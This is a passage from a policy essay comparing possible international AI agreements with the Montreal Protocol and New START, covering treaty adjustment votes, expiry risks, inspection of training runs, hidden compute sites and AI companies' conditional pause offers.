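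The same test applies to promises about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the United States, China and Russia were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Such a commitment could prevent a terrible accident. But if none of the three wants to let AI launch its missiles, they could keep the commitment for decades without showing that they would also keep a limit on AI training.

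### A treaty that its members can tighten by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes close to bounded discretion between states. Its members can change the limits on producing or consuming a listed chemical, and the dates those limits take effect, without each country having to ratify the change.

Under the *Montreal Protocol*, members base these adjustments on scientific assessments. They must all receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting where they vote on it. They must try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if they fail. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, as *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* sets out. A chemical company therefore has about a year's warning. *Adjustments to the Montreal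 Protocol*, a list from the UN's environment agency (UNEP), includes adjustments from 1992, 1995 and 1997. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold without years of ratification, and companies would know in advance how the threshold could change. But a year's delay would matter more than it does for chemicals. If training became three times as efficient in that year, members would have to vote for a threshold one third as high as the one that seemed right when they voted.

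The voting rule would be harder to copy. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this requirement with separate majorities among the developing countries that have special terms and among the other members. Both versions protect large groups from being outvoted, but neither guarantees any single country a veto. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over any rule about their most advanced AI. A threshold could then change only when both agreed, and the vote would mainly save the time that ratification takes.

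Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite research suggesting that it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. They were judging its first years. States may find it easier to begin with modest duties and a procedure for tightening them, but by Downs and colleagues' reasoning, they would need stronger enforcement as the duties grew. The protocol provides some enforcement by restricting trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined. An AI agreement might do the same with advanced chips.

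Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves evidence that other countries can collect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. They could do this from air samples, without entering a factory, but air samples cannot reveal a secret AI model.

### How New START ended

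New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full extension two weeks after President Biden took office in 2021, just before the treaty would have lapsed.

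New START's limits were useful to the United States and Russia as long as each expected the other to observe them. Both relied on that expectation when planning how to replace their missiles, submarines and bombers. The treaty also let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that, before the COVID-19 pandemic, these visits helped the two sides check each other's data.

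The fixed term didn't keep Russia fully inside the treaty until the end. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that Putin and the Biden administration both promised to respect the limits on weapons. The US State Department later judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it slightly for parts of 2024. So the limits largely held without inspections, at least for three years. Each side could still watch the other by satellite, and neither could gain much from a few extra warheads.

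As New START neared its end, the United States and Russia both had reason to prepare for the loss of its limits. In July 2025 the US Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work could start only after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. In September Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

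The expiry date also let each side bring in other demands, as happened when the US cybersecurity law lapsed. American officials wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. One of them, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). China refused to take part, saying the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first. Russia wanted a broader improvement in relations.

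A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that on 20 November a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said a meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders could be a starting point, but called talk of formal negotiations starting soon groundless.

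An AI treaty with a single end date would encourage states to make the same preparations. They could reduce the danger by deciding on renewal two or three years before the treaty expired, or by letting the old limits continue until they agreed on new ones. Neither step would help much if one side no longer wanted any limits.

The comparison with New START is also generous to AI agreements, because neither side could break out of the treaty overnight. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. Loading weapons onto bombers could take days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling empty American missile silos would take years. The other side would have time to notice and respond. A state that had secretly trained a powerful model could copy it to thousands of computers much faster.

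### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI training would need a way to find out who was training what. Satellites help to count missile silos, and they can also help to find large data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. But they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Inspectors could learn more on site. They could count the chips and require the developer to save records throughout training. They could then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training and compare the results with the records. If the developer had falsified 2 per cent of the pieces, 100 random checks would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But developers would fear that the inspectors might steal their model's weights or methods, whereas a nuclear inspector can count warheads without learning how to build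 one.

Checks at declared sites would also miss a secret site, which could be smaller each year. Suppose an agreement bans any training run larger than 100,000 chips can complete in 100 days. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after three years a hidden site would need only about 3,700 of the same chips to train an equally capable model in the same time. At the tenfold rate that Ho guessed for Epoch AI, it would need only 100. A hidden warhead doesn't become easier to make in this way once a treaty is in force. An AI agreement would therefore need to track chips from the factory onwards, and to improve its inspections even if its limits stayed the same.

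The more a state could gain by cheating, the better the inspections have to be. If a secret training run is worth 30 to a state that would lose 50 if caught, inspections need more than a 60 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the run might bring a decisive military advantage worth 500, even certain detection would not deter the state. Inspections could still help if they found the run early enough for others to stop it or catch up. This is a reason to agree on limits well before any single model could be decisive.

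By the time New START ended, its inspectors had fifteen years of treaty practice, and Washington and Moscow had been limiting their strategic weapons since 1972. No two governments have comparable experience inspecting each other's AI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that nuclear powers that won't admit inspectors agree to make their launchers easier to monitor from space. The equivalent for AI would probably need equipment inside the data centre, and each side would have to trust that the other had neither tampered with it nor used it to spy.

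### Pauses that wait for everyone else

AI companies have made verification a condition of their own restraint. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to stop first. The proposals also left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

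The condition addresses Fearon's problem, because nobody would have to stop while a rival continued. It also means the companies have promised very little so far, since nobody can yet verify the pause they describe. Anthropic went further in November when it decided to delay its next training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same, but a six-week delay risks much less than an open-ended pause.

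A company can't satisfy the condition alone. Anthropic and a Chinese developer have no right to inspect each other's data centres, so their governments would have to agree on access and pass laws to require it. Those laws would be open to the same doubts as any other promise to a foreign state, because an election or executive order could undermine them.

Companies could still make their offers more believable in the meantime. They could say which test result would trigger a pause and whom they would accept as a judge. They could also let outside inspectors try out verification methods in the companies' own data centres. They would lose little of their lead by doing this, and it would give governments some evidence about whether a pause could be verified.
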